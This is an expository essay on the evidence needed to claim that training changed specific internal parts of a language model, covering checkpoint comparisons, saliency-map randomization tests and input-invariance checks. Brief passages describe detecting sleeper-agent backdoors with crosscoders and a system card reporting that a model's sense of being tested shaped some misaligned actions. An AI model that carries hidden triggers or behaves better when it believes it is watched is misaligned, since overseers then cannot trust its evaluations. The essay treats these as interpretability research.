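# Standards of evidence for mechanistic claims about what training changes in a model

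## What a mechanistic claim about training asserts

A mechanistic claim is a statement that named internal parts of a model produce a behaviour in a stated way. Language model researchers often make such claims about training. They compare a model before and after a round of training, see that its behaviour has changed, and attribute the change to a neuron, an attention head or some other internal part. This work belongs to the field of mechanistic interpretability, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

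Arguments over what such explanations prove are older than today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, connects recent debates to earlier ones about saliency maps, which score each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output.

### Models, training and checkpoints

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, so the vector for "it" can pick up content from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP works on each position separately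 and consists of many neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the MLP's output.

The running vector at each position is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Write h₀ for the token's starting vector, and a₁ and m₁ for what the attention heads and the MLP of layer 1 add. The state after two layers is then

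h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂,

and so on up the stack. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last state into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and a standard function (softmax) turns them into probabilities. Because the state is a sum, a researcher can ask what one head or neuron contributed to it. The terms are not independent, though. Layer 2 computes a₂ from the state that layer 1 left behind, so removing m₁ changes everything downstream as well.

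Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what each component computes. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same prediction task on a much smaller set of prompts with good example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a rater preferred. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests.

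A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. A claim about training always involves a base checkpoint, saved before the training in question, and a post-trained checkpoint, saved after it. The base checkpoint need not be a raw pretrained model. For example, a team studying DPO would usually start from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

### Four claims in one sentence

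Consider the sentence "preference training made the model polite by silencing these neurons". Sentences like it turn up in real disputes, such as the one over how DPO makes a model less toxic, and they read as a single claim. This one contains four:

- The behavioural claim: the model is more polite after the training than before it.
- The difference claim: these neurons are less active in the post-trained checkpoint than in the base checkpoint.
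- The mediation claim: the drop in their activity produces the politeness.
- The training claim: the preference data caused the drop.

A claim that training changed a model's behavior can be true while a claim about how it did so is false, as a hypothetical case shows. A company post-trains its customer-service model in one run, using supervised fine-tuning on archived replies and DPO on pairs in which annotators preferred the more polite reply. On 500 test messages, the share of polite replies rises from 40% to 90%. An engineer suspects that training changed twelve neurons that fire on curt phrases, but measures the same average activation in both checkpoints. Training made the model more polite through some mechanism that doesn't change these neurons' average activation.

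*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined whether "entropy neurons" explain why base models and their post-trained versions differ in confidence, meaning how much probability they put on the tokens they choose. These neurons make the output distribution flatter or sharper without changing the ranking of tokens. The study used output weights to pick ten such neurons per model from the last MLP layer, and found that the base and post-trained models largely shared them. It concluded that these neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. That is a bit stronger than the evidence supports, because the evidence concerns the neurons' output weights, and the same neurons could still fire more or less often after training.

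Suppose the engineer had found that the average activation of the twelve neurons fell from 3.0 to 0.4. The difference claim is true, but when the engineer forces the neurons back to their old activation, 89% of replies stay polite. The neurons were reacting to curt words in the reply as the model wrote it, so their activation fell because the replies had become polite and contained few of those words.

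Idle differences like these are common and hard to distinguish from the ones that matter. A crosscoder is a feature dictionary, a learned list of directions in a model's activations, trained on two models at once to show which features they share. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, applied one to "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. The crosscoder found the features for the hidden behaviour but did not separate them from many unrelated features that also differed. Later versions may separate them better. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) changes the training objective to favour directions that differ between the models, and reports that the resulting crosscoder isolated directions causally responsible for the trained behaviour in ten test models.

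In a third version of the story, forcing the neurons back to their earlier activity cuts polite replies to 45%. The drop in activity then accounts for 45 of the 50 points gained, which appears to support the mediation claim. The company repeats the run with the archived replies but without the preference pairs. The same neurons become inactive and politeness reaches 88%, so the archived replies were enough and the annotators' preference pairs added almost nothing.

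### The tools

Most of the evidence for such claims comes from a few families of methods. Saliency maps and related attribution methods score parts of the input. The logit lens decodes a middle-layer state with the model's final output matrix to show which next tokens that state already favours, and the tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another run or another model and measures the effect on the output. Path patching does this only for the connection between two chosen components. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would show. Rai and colleagues note that this takes just two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together.

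Circuit analysis looks for a subset of components and connections that carries out a task. In a well-known example, a pair of attention heads continues repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier, one head records which token followed "D", and the other promotes that token when "D" appears again. Feature dictionaries, including sparse autoencoders and crosscoders, express an activation as a sum of a few learned directions that people can try to label.

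These methods give evidence about different parts of the politeness sentence. Evidence from the lenses and dictionaries is correlational, so on its own it can support at most the difference claim. Patching can test mediation.

### Evidence for a difference

A measurement such as "silencing these neurons makes the post-trained model ruder" is evidence about one model. Evidence that two checkpoints differ requires measuring both in the same way on the same inputs, then estimating the difference and the uncertainty of that difference. A separate result for each model is not enough. If silencing the neurons has a significant effect in the post-trained model (p = 0.03) but not in the base model (p = 0.08), the two effects could still be almost the same size.

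Biologists know this mistake well. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles whose titles reported such an effect. In 111 of them, the researchers tested the effect separately in females and males and took the unequal p-values as evidence of a sex difference. They should have tested whether the effect differed between the sexes, and the same test applies to comparisons between checkpoints.

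For explanations, the fullest version of the argument comes from Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*. They start from an intervention I, which turns one checkpoint into the next, and a metric B, which gives each checkpoint a score for some behaviour. The change in behaviour is

ΔB = B(M_post) − B(M_pre), where M_post = I(M_pre).

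A behavioural shift occurs when the size of ΔB exceeds a threshold chosen in advance for that metric and use. In their illustration, a medical assistant correctly urges immediate care in 85% of emergencies. After fine-tuning on medical facts the figure is 90%, and after a further intervention it is 20%. With a threshold of 10 points, only the last step is a shift, and M_pre is the model that scored 90%. (The last intervention is a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, since their framework covers more than training.)

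The size of a reported change also depends on the scale. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning, divides each rise by the largest rise possible from the base rate. A rise from 10% to 20% then counts as 0.11, and a rise from 80% to 90% counts as 0.5, although both are 10 points. The benchmark also trains each configuration only once, so its error bars leave out the variation between training runs. Attributing a change in behaviour to a training method, rather than to one run of it, requires measuring that variation.

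An ordinary explanation accounts for the output of a single model. Applied to M_post, it can identify the features that drive the output but not whether they were already present in M_pre. Ciaperoni and colleagues call this underdetermination. They illustrate it with a small model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, whose rate of recommending urgent care on 93 urgent scenarios fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. For one prompt, a saliency map of M_post alone gave "headache" the highest score, but subtracting the map for M_pre showed that the influence of "mild" had grown most. They also trained a feature dictionary on both checkpoints. Of the 20 features that had shifted most, eight had become less active, and none of those eight was among the 20 most active features in M_post. That is almost bound to happen, and it matters a good deal for the politeness sentence because a study of the post-trained model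 alone will tend to miss the features that training made less active.

A mechanistic claim about training therefore has to include M_pre, but explaining each model separately and comparing the explanations is not enough. If the two explanations use different prompts or separately trained dictionaries, a mismatch between them may come from the measurement. Two checkpoints also differ in many ways unrelated to ΔB, as the sleeper-agent features showed. Subtracting saliency maps has this second weakness, and Ciaperoni and colleagues describe its result as mainly correlational. When they patched the state of M_pre's third-to-last layer into M_post, urgent-care recommendations rose back to 22.6%, recovering roughly two thirds of the loss. This evidence is causal but coarse, because patching the final layer would trivially reproduce M_pre's outputs, as they note, and a whole layer's state taken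 two layers earlier must carry much of the same content.

Two explanations placed side by side still leave out the training, because they depend only on the two sets of weights. If two different training runs turned M_pre into the same M_post, they would yield the same pair of explanations, so we could not tell from the pair which ingredient was responsible. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore define a comparative explanation as a function of M_pre, M_post and I together, and set ten requirements for it.

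One of their experiments shows how the attribution can go wrong. Adding the words "but it's probably something serious" to the urgent scenarios made an 8-billion-parameter base model recommend urgent care significantly more often, but had almost no effect after the model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice. A third model, fine-tuned on unrelated creative writing, showed no significant response either. They conclude that the insensitivity to alarming words was not specific to the medical training, although comparing only the first two models would suggest that it was. I would make a weaker claim if the biologists' rule applies to controls as well. The 95% interval for the base model's response runs from 2.2 to 17.2 points and the creative-writing model's from −4.3 to 12.9, so the two may not differ, and neither explanation is proven.

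This standard is arguably too strict for researchers who only want to know where to look, since they can do without a causal account. Anthropic compares studying the differences between models to using a "diff" tool, which lets programmers review the 50 lines that changed and skip the million that did not. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares only the two models' logits, without examining their internals, to find traces of what fine-tuning was for, even on unrelated text. A list of differences is useful for that kind of search. But unlike a typical code edit, fine-tuning can shift nearly every weight a little, so the list is long, and a change's presence on it is little evidence that the change matters.

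### Who relies on these claims

Developers use such claims to choose training methods and interpret test results. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), published with the model, reports evidence that the model's internal representations of being tested grew stronger during training and affect some of its behavior. In terms of the four claims, this asserts a difference and a degree of mediation. The card adds that the relevant features explained only a small part of the variation in misaligned actions in one analysis, and that Anthropic did not yet understand the mechanism. A developer who misjudges how much a model's good conduct depends on recognizing tests may trust scores that overstate how well it will behave in use, or spend months suppressing a harmless feature.

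Auditors and release committees also have to decide whether to approve updates to a model. Ciaperoni and colleagues propose a "transition report" that records the shift, its location and the controls. A committee could use it to hold back an update until the developer has fixed the problem. They argue that the EU's AI Act and some US state laws already support this kind of oversight, but say that such a report does not itself establish compliance. An auditor who accepts a false mediation claim may approve a repair to neurons that never carried the behaviour.

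For safety researchers, who want to build monitors and corrections based on what they find, a wrong claim can stay hidden for longer. A monitor on the twelve curt-phrase neurons will detect nothing if the next round of training makes the model rude by another route. Barez and colleagues warn that even a causally validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control, in part because of the "hydra effect", in which other components compensate for the one a researcher has disabled.

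## Whether an explanation depends on what the model learned

Post-training changes a model's weights, so a method can give evidence about that change only if its results depend on the weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular methods for explaining image classifiers did not meet this basic requirement. When they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, some of the explanations hardly changed.

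Until then, many researchers had judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. Checking a map more directly is hard because nobody knows what the correct map is. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that a map has one unknown score per pixel but only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many maps fit that prediction.

### The methods under test

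Write f(x) for the score that a classifier gives to one class on image x. The main methods are:

- **Gradient:** ∂f/∂x, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes.
- **Gradient times input:** each pixel's gradient multiplied by the pixel's value.
- **Integrated gradients:** the average gradient along a straight line from a reference point x̄, often a black image, to x, multiplied by x − x̄.
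- **Guided Backpropagation:** the gradient, except that negative values become zero on the way back through each ReLU (a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise).
- **GradCAM:** a coarse heat map that adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient, and keeps the positive part.

Two variants also matter below. SmoothGrad averages a map over noisy copies of the image, and Guided GradCAM multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backpropagation.

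### The randomization tests

Adebayo and colleagues first made a comparison without randomization, between saliency maps from Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photos, and the output of an edge detector. An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image and uses no model or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Someone who sees a bird's outline in a saliency map may conclude that the classifier relied on the outline, but an edge detector would draw the same outline whatever the classifier had learned.

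The map's resemblance to edges in the image is weak evidence about whether it depends on the model, since a good classifier may well use edges. The randomization tests check that dependence directly.

One test randomizes the weights. In the cascading version, the researchers re-initialized the output layer, then the layer below it, and so on down to the input, recomputing the map at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomized a single layer and left the others as trained, to show which layers a map depends on. They repeated both versions on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

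In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorize, so its accuracy on new images stays at chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the true diagnoses, the map doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses. This test is closer than weight randomization to comparing two checkpoints, because both networks have been trained.

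To measure how much a map changed, they used:

- Spearman rank correlation, which measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, once with the scores' signs and once with absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two pictures.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarize the directions of edges.

As a calibration, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random noise. All of these measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

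The gradient and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. In the weight tests, their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, Guided Backpropagation's maps were virtually indistinguishable before and after the researchers randomized every weight. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class.

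Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. A bird's shape remained visible after many stages of randomization. SSIM and the absolute rank correlation stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a later review, counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

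### Why integrated gradients kept its picture

Integrated gradients scores a pixel by multiplying x − x̄, which depends on the image and the reference point, by an average gradient, which comes from the model. Randomizing the weights changes only the gradient. With a black reference point, a black pixel scores zero under any weights and a bright pixel can score high, so the outline of a digit remains visible. Because x − x̄ is never negative here, the gradient alone determines the sign of a score. Under random weights, that sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the signed correlation disappears.

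A model with two inputs shows how much an absolute map can hide. Let f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, with input (3, 4) and a reference point of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives scores of 6 and −4, which add up to the output, 2. Now flip the signs of both weights. The scores become −6 and 4, and the output becomes −2. The absolute map is (6, 4) in both cases, although everything that raised the output of one model lowers the output of the other. The signed map reverses. (In the randomization tests each weight gets its own random sign, so the signed correlation goes to 0 and not to −1.)

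Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had introduced integrated gradients with a colleague the year before, argued in *A Note about* that this was the whole problem with an earlier workshop version of the study. The workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had relied on absolute values and included the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image and score zero under any weights. Such shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. Two lists with zeros in the same half of their positions and unrelated positive numbers elsewhere have a rank correlation above 0.8.

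When Sundararajan and Taly dropped the black pixels, the absolute correlation fell sharply after randomization of the output layer alone, then levelled off at about 0.4. They showed that chance would produce this level of correlation. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives maps that correlate at 0.424 on average, because both contain the image. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated by comparing a map with pure noise, which sets the chance level at zero, far too low for two maps of the same image.

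Sundararajan and Taly also drew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colours, and parts of a handwritten "8" switched from one colour to the other as the network became random. They conceded that people look at the pictures, not the scores, and that more work was needed on how viewers interpret such differences. Adebayo and colleagues reported signed results in the final paper but kept their warning that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, since the digit was clearly recognizable even in two-colour maps from a network trained on shuffled labels.

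I think both sides are right. The scores depend on the weights, but the usual visualization of them mostly shows the input image. A researcher who cites integrated gradients as evidence about training should therefore cite the signed scores.

### What a failure proves, and what a pass proves

The argument against a method that fails has two premises:

1. The task requires information about the learned weights.
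2. The method's output does not vary with those weights.

It follows that the method cannot serve the task. The reasoning is valid, so a defender has to reject a premise.

The first premise holds for any claim about what training changed, but not for every use of a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that a map that doesn't depend on the weights can still carry information about the network's architecture. They analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. Pixels in a uniform region have the same active units and therefore the same gradient. Pixels along an edge have a different gradient, so the map shows edges even when the weights are random.

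The second premise is harder to establish. An experiment can show only that a map varied little under one kind of randomization, by one measure, on one set of images. Most of the later dispute is about whether this evidence was enough.

Passing this check is much weaker evidence than failing it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes it as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Passing isn't sufficient, because a method can depend on the weights without explaining anything. For example, a program could use a model's weights to seed a random number generator and print the resulting noise as a saliency map. It would pass because changing any weight changes the noise.

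*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) shows that a small repair to a saliency method can be enough to pass these checks. The method computes a gradient-times-input map for every label and keeps a pixel only if the chosen label gives it a more extreme score than every other label. In a random network, each label is equally likely to give a pixel its most extreme score, so with hundreds of labels the map goes almost blank. The paper also gives theoretical reasons to expect that a trained network's map keeps enough of its content. But passing the checks shows only that the map changes, not that the remaining pixels are the ones the classifier used.

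Testing a method on a trained model and a random network may also not be enough to support claims about post-training. A method that easily distinguishes those two could still be too coarse to distinguish a base checkpoint from its post-trained version, because the checkpoints may be very close, while a random network is about as different from a trained one as a network can be.

### Objections to the tests

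Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounded the result. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfect. In causal terms, the task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researcher tests it on. They propose averaging over the tasks t that an image x could belong to:

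Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x),

where S is the saliency map, Mₜ a model trained on task t, and M′ a random model. The original test used only the ordinary task for each image.

They then designed tasks in which the right answer is not simply "the object". In one, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Its Guided Backpropagation maps for intact digits differed clearly from a random network's, although the method had failed on ordinary MNIST. In another, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. A pretrained network's maps highlighted both photographs at first, but only the relevant one after the network was fine-tuned on these pairs to about 77% accuracy.

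That last experiment compares a base and a post-trained checkpoint, and Guided Backpropagation, which supposedly does not depend on the model, produced different results for the two. The evidence is a handful of example pictures with no similarity scores, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on what a network learned. It does not refute the weaker claim in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), which found that the results of Guided Backpropagation and similar methods did not depend on the weights in the higher layers of VGG-16, a common image classifier. The two findings are compatible if training on the new tasks also changed the lower layers, which seems likely but which neither study tested.

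The outcome also depends on the kind of data and on how researchers measure similarity. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran integrated gradients with and without the factor x − x̄. On images, leaving it out roughly halved the SSIM between the maps of the original and the randomized network. The rank correlation was near zero either way, so the same maps could pass the sanity check by one measure and fail it by another. They add that randomization can make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, and that how much depends on how the random weights are drawn.

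The problem largely went away on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and both versions of integrated gradients changed as soon as the researchers randomized the model's layers. A token's importance is the sum of the scores along its vector. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, which removes most of the contribution of x − x̄. Researchers therefore can't assume that a method will pass or fail on a language model because it did so on photographs.

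In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) concluded from 15 images that sanity check results depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. Guided Backpropagation behaved like the plain gradient on one detector because it alters the gradient only at ReLUs, and that detector has none.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes a more fundamental criticism. It proves that pure noise gets nearly the best possible score on the test. SSIM contains a factor that depends on how two pictures vary together, and that factor is close to zero for two unrelated noise patterns. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why the gradient does well on the test.

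Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top of a network is random. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to contribute more than weak ones to the layers above, even when those layers are random. Suppose a unit with random weights receives equally many strong and weak activations, and the strong ones are at least ten times larger. By their theorem, the chance that the weak ones contribute more is about 3%. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve even more. When they randomized one layer of a network with skip connections, its 1,000 class scores stayed correlated with the originals and the explanation barely changed. A transformer's residual stream works the same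 way, so randomizing a single layer of a language model may be a weak test.

Binder and colleagues had noticed that a different test gave nearly the opposite ranking. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network by fixed sharing rules, beat the gradient and integrated gradients. I would not read too much into this result, because blurring destroys edges, so the test may give higher scores to methods that highlight them, and five of the six authors had helped to invent LRP. They conclude only that the randomization test can show whether the weights affect an explanation at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

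Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One revision averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. This made the gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation, as one would expect if noise had been helping the gradient. The gap between the best and worst methods narrowed only slightly, though, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on VGG-16. The other revision randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

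q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the original map, ê the map after randomization, and ξ the entropy of the distribution of scores in a map. By this measure Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient.

The revised tests were generally slightly more reliable than the original. But in some settings the entropy version ranked purely random scores above GradCAM or SmoothGrad, so it seems no better suited to ranking methods than the original test. Hedström and colleagues also report that every method they tested changed to some degree under randomization, so all of them, including Guided Backpropagation, pass if any change counts as passing.

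### Whether explanations reveal what a model learned

A better test is to train a model to rely on something known and check whether the explanation identifies it. The 2020 debugging study did this with a classifier of birds and dogs. Every bird in the training images appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest, and the network learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted pictures of empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy. The saliency maps highlighted the background.

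Explanation maps were poor at revealing wrong training labels. Researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared maps of the same image from a network trained on its correct label and one trained on its incorrect label. The two maps were similar for every method, with a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. This included the gradient, which had passed the 2018 tests. In another experiment, 54 participants judged whether a model was fit for sale, and they relied mainly on its predictions rather than the maps.

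*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added a more relevant control, a model that does not use the artefact. The researchers trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray and checked that others did not rely on it. They then showed images with the tag to both kinds of network and measured how closely each map matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the average structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps.

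| Task and method | Network that uses the tag | Network that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The gradient pointed to the tag almost as strongly in networks that did not use it as in networks that did, and for dog breeds more strongly. An auditor who saw only a map from one of the networks that did not would raise a false alarm. The 2022 study criticizes Guided Backpropagation for having the highest false-alarm scores, which is fair if the auditor has only one model. If the auditor can compare two models, the difference between the columns matters instead, and it is larger for Guided Backpropagation in both tasks. The 2018 randomization tests would have led a researcher to choose the gradient.

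All the saliency methods performed poorly when the artefact was a blurred background, which is hard to see. In a study with 200 participants, those who didn't know what to look for never conclusively rejected the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect such artefacts even when nobody knows about them in advance.

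### What current work has kept

The 2018 ranking of saliency methods has not held up, but Yona and Greenfeld, Binder and colleagues, and Hedström and colleagues all accept the requirement behind it, that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. Language model researchers apply the same requirement to newer tools, for instance by training feature dictionaries on transformers with random weights. Controls on post-training are a counterpart to shuffled labels, and they test which ingredient of the training caused a change.

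The dispute also produced some practical rules for running such a test. Researchers should keep the signs of the scores and randomize either the whole network or its layers from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers don't preserve the explanation. They should also work out what similarity two unrelated models would show on the same input, since it can be far above zero, and treat the result as a yes or a no.

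## Whether an explanation changes when nothing relevant has changed

A randomization test checks that an explanation changes when the model does. For claims about training, it is just as important to check that an explanation stays the same when the model's behaviour does, because a method that fails this check will make two equivalent checkpoints look different. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) proposed one such check, called input invariance, which requires an explanation to stay the same if the model cancels out a change to its input.

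### A shift that the network cancels out

A unit in a network's first layer computes w·x + b₁ before its ReLU. Suppose someone adds the same vector m to every image. The unit's sum grows by w·m, and a new bias removes the extra term:

b₂ = b₁ − w·m, so that w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + b₁.

With this correction in every first-layer unit, the second network produces the same output for each shifted image as the first network does for the original image. The two networks also have the same weights and the same gradient of the output with respect to the input.

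Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST digits, with pixels running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then shifted every pixel by −1 and made a second network by adjusting the first one's biases to cancel the shift, with no further training. The two networks therefore gave the same outputs, and both were 98.3% accurate, so any difference between their saliency maps came from the saliency method.

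The gradient and Guided Backpropagation each gave the same map for both networks, but gradient times input and LRP gave different maps. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both when its reference point was a black image, but different maps when it was a vector of zeros. SmoothGrad passed or failed with the method it averaged. Guided Backpropagation passed here but had done badly when researchers randomized the weights, so passing one of these checks is little evidence that a method will pass the other.

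The problem appears in a single neuron with weight w = 2, bias b = 0 and input x = 0.5, a mid-grey pixel. The output is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and gradient times input is also 1, so the method attributes the whole output to the pixel. If we shift the input by −1, the pixel becomes −0.5, and the bias becomes 0 − 2 × (−1) = 2 to compensate. The output is still 2 × (−0.5) + 2 = 1, but gradient times input is now 2 × (−0.5) = −1, so the same grey pixel appears to count against the output.

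Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by x − x̄, the difference between the input and the reference point. In the original encoding, black is 0. After the shift, black is −1 and white is 0. With a reference of −1, the neuron's score is 2 × (−0.5 + 1) = 1, as before, but with a reference of 0 it is −1. A researcher who leaves the reference at 0 is therefore comparing the digit with a white image, probably without meaning to.

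### Planting a picture in the map

A black reference can fail too. Kindermans and colleagues defined it as a uniform image at the lowest pixel value in the data, so it adjusts when every pixel shifts by the same amount but not when the shift varies across the image. When they added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the model's biases to compensate, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps with either reference.

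They could also choose what the map would show. If a pixel has gradient g, gradient times input gives it the score g(x + m) after the shift. To get a score of s on one particular image, solve for the shift:

m = s/g − x.

For s they used a hand-drawn cat, and they limited the shift to ±0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with both references, although the network cancels the cat out by construction. Among the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution passed every time. It derives its reference from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift leaves alone. (Six of the eight authors had helped to develop it.)

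### Is the requirement fair?

The two networks do receive different numbers, and one could argue that different inputs may have different explanations. But the numbers encode the same picture. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare this to temperature: a feature's score shouldn't depend on whether the model receives it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Their version of the requirement converts the reference point as well. If f₂ gives at cx + d the output that f₁ gives at x, then a method A should satisfy

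A(x, x̄, f₁) = A(cx + d, cx̄ + d, f₂).

Integrated gradients meets this condition. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves it for a family of methods that includes integrated gradients. When a variable is rescaled by c and shifted by d, its distance from the reference grows by a factor of c, the gradient shrinks by the same factor, and d cancels. For a shift alone, the path from x̄ + m to x + m has the same length and the same gradients as the path from x̄ to x, so the map is identical for any m.

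Kindermans and colleagues got a different result because they shifted the input but not the zero reference. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) objects that this comparison "lacks fairness", since the black reference moved with the data, and reports that shifting the zero reference by the same uniform amount restored the original map.

The Celsius example also shows how much the choice of transformation affects which methods pass. If we multiply the neuron's input by 10 and divide its weight by 10, the output stays at 1, and so does gradient times input, but the gradient falls from 2 to 0.2. Rescaling only some pixels changes the shape of the gradient map. So the gradient passes for shifts and fails for changes of scale, while gradient times input does the reverse. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only constant shifts.

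### Is the reference point a flaw?

Proponents of integrated gradients say the reference is part of the question an attribution answers. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) defined attribution relative to a reference from the start, on the grounds that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄). For the single neuron with a zero reference, that is 1 − 0 = 1 before the shift and 1 − 2 = −1 after it. The first score correctly explains why the output is 1 and not 0, and the second why it is 1 and not 2. Sundararajan and colleagues also advise checking that the model's output at the reference is close to zero. This check would have ruled out the zero reference after the shift, because the output there is 2.

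Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, recommend choosing a reference that matches the question being asked. To explain why an essay got a B+, they would compare it only with essays that got an A−. In one example, a model predicted that a loan applicant with a high income had a 28% risk of default, high enough for rejection. The applicant's debt-to-income ratio contributed 0.00 to the prediction when compared with all applications, but 0.03 when compared with accepted ones. The first comparison would have given the wrong answer to someone who wanted to know how this applicant differed from the successful ones.

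This defence works for integrated gradients when the researcher states the reference and has a reason for it, but it doesn't help a reader who never learns what the reference was. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that gradient times input and LRP can be read as implicitly using a reference of zero, so a researcher can use one without ever choosing it. The cat experiment shows that readers also need to know about the preprocessing, because "we used a black image" is not enough information if the data had an unusual shift.

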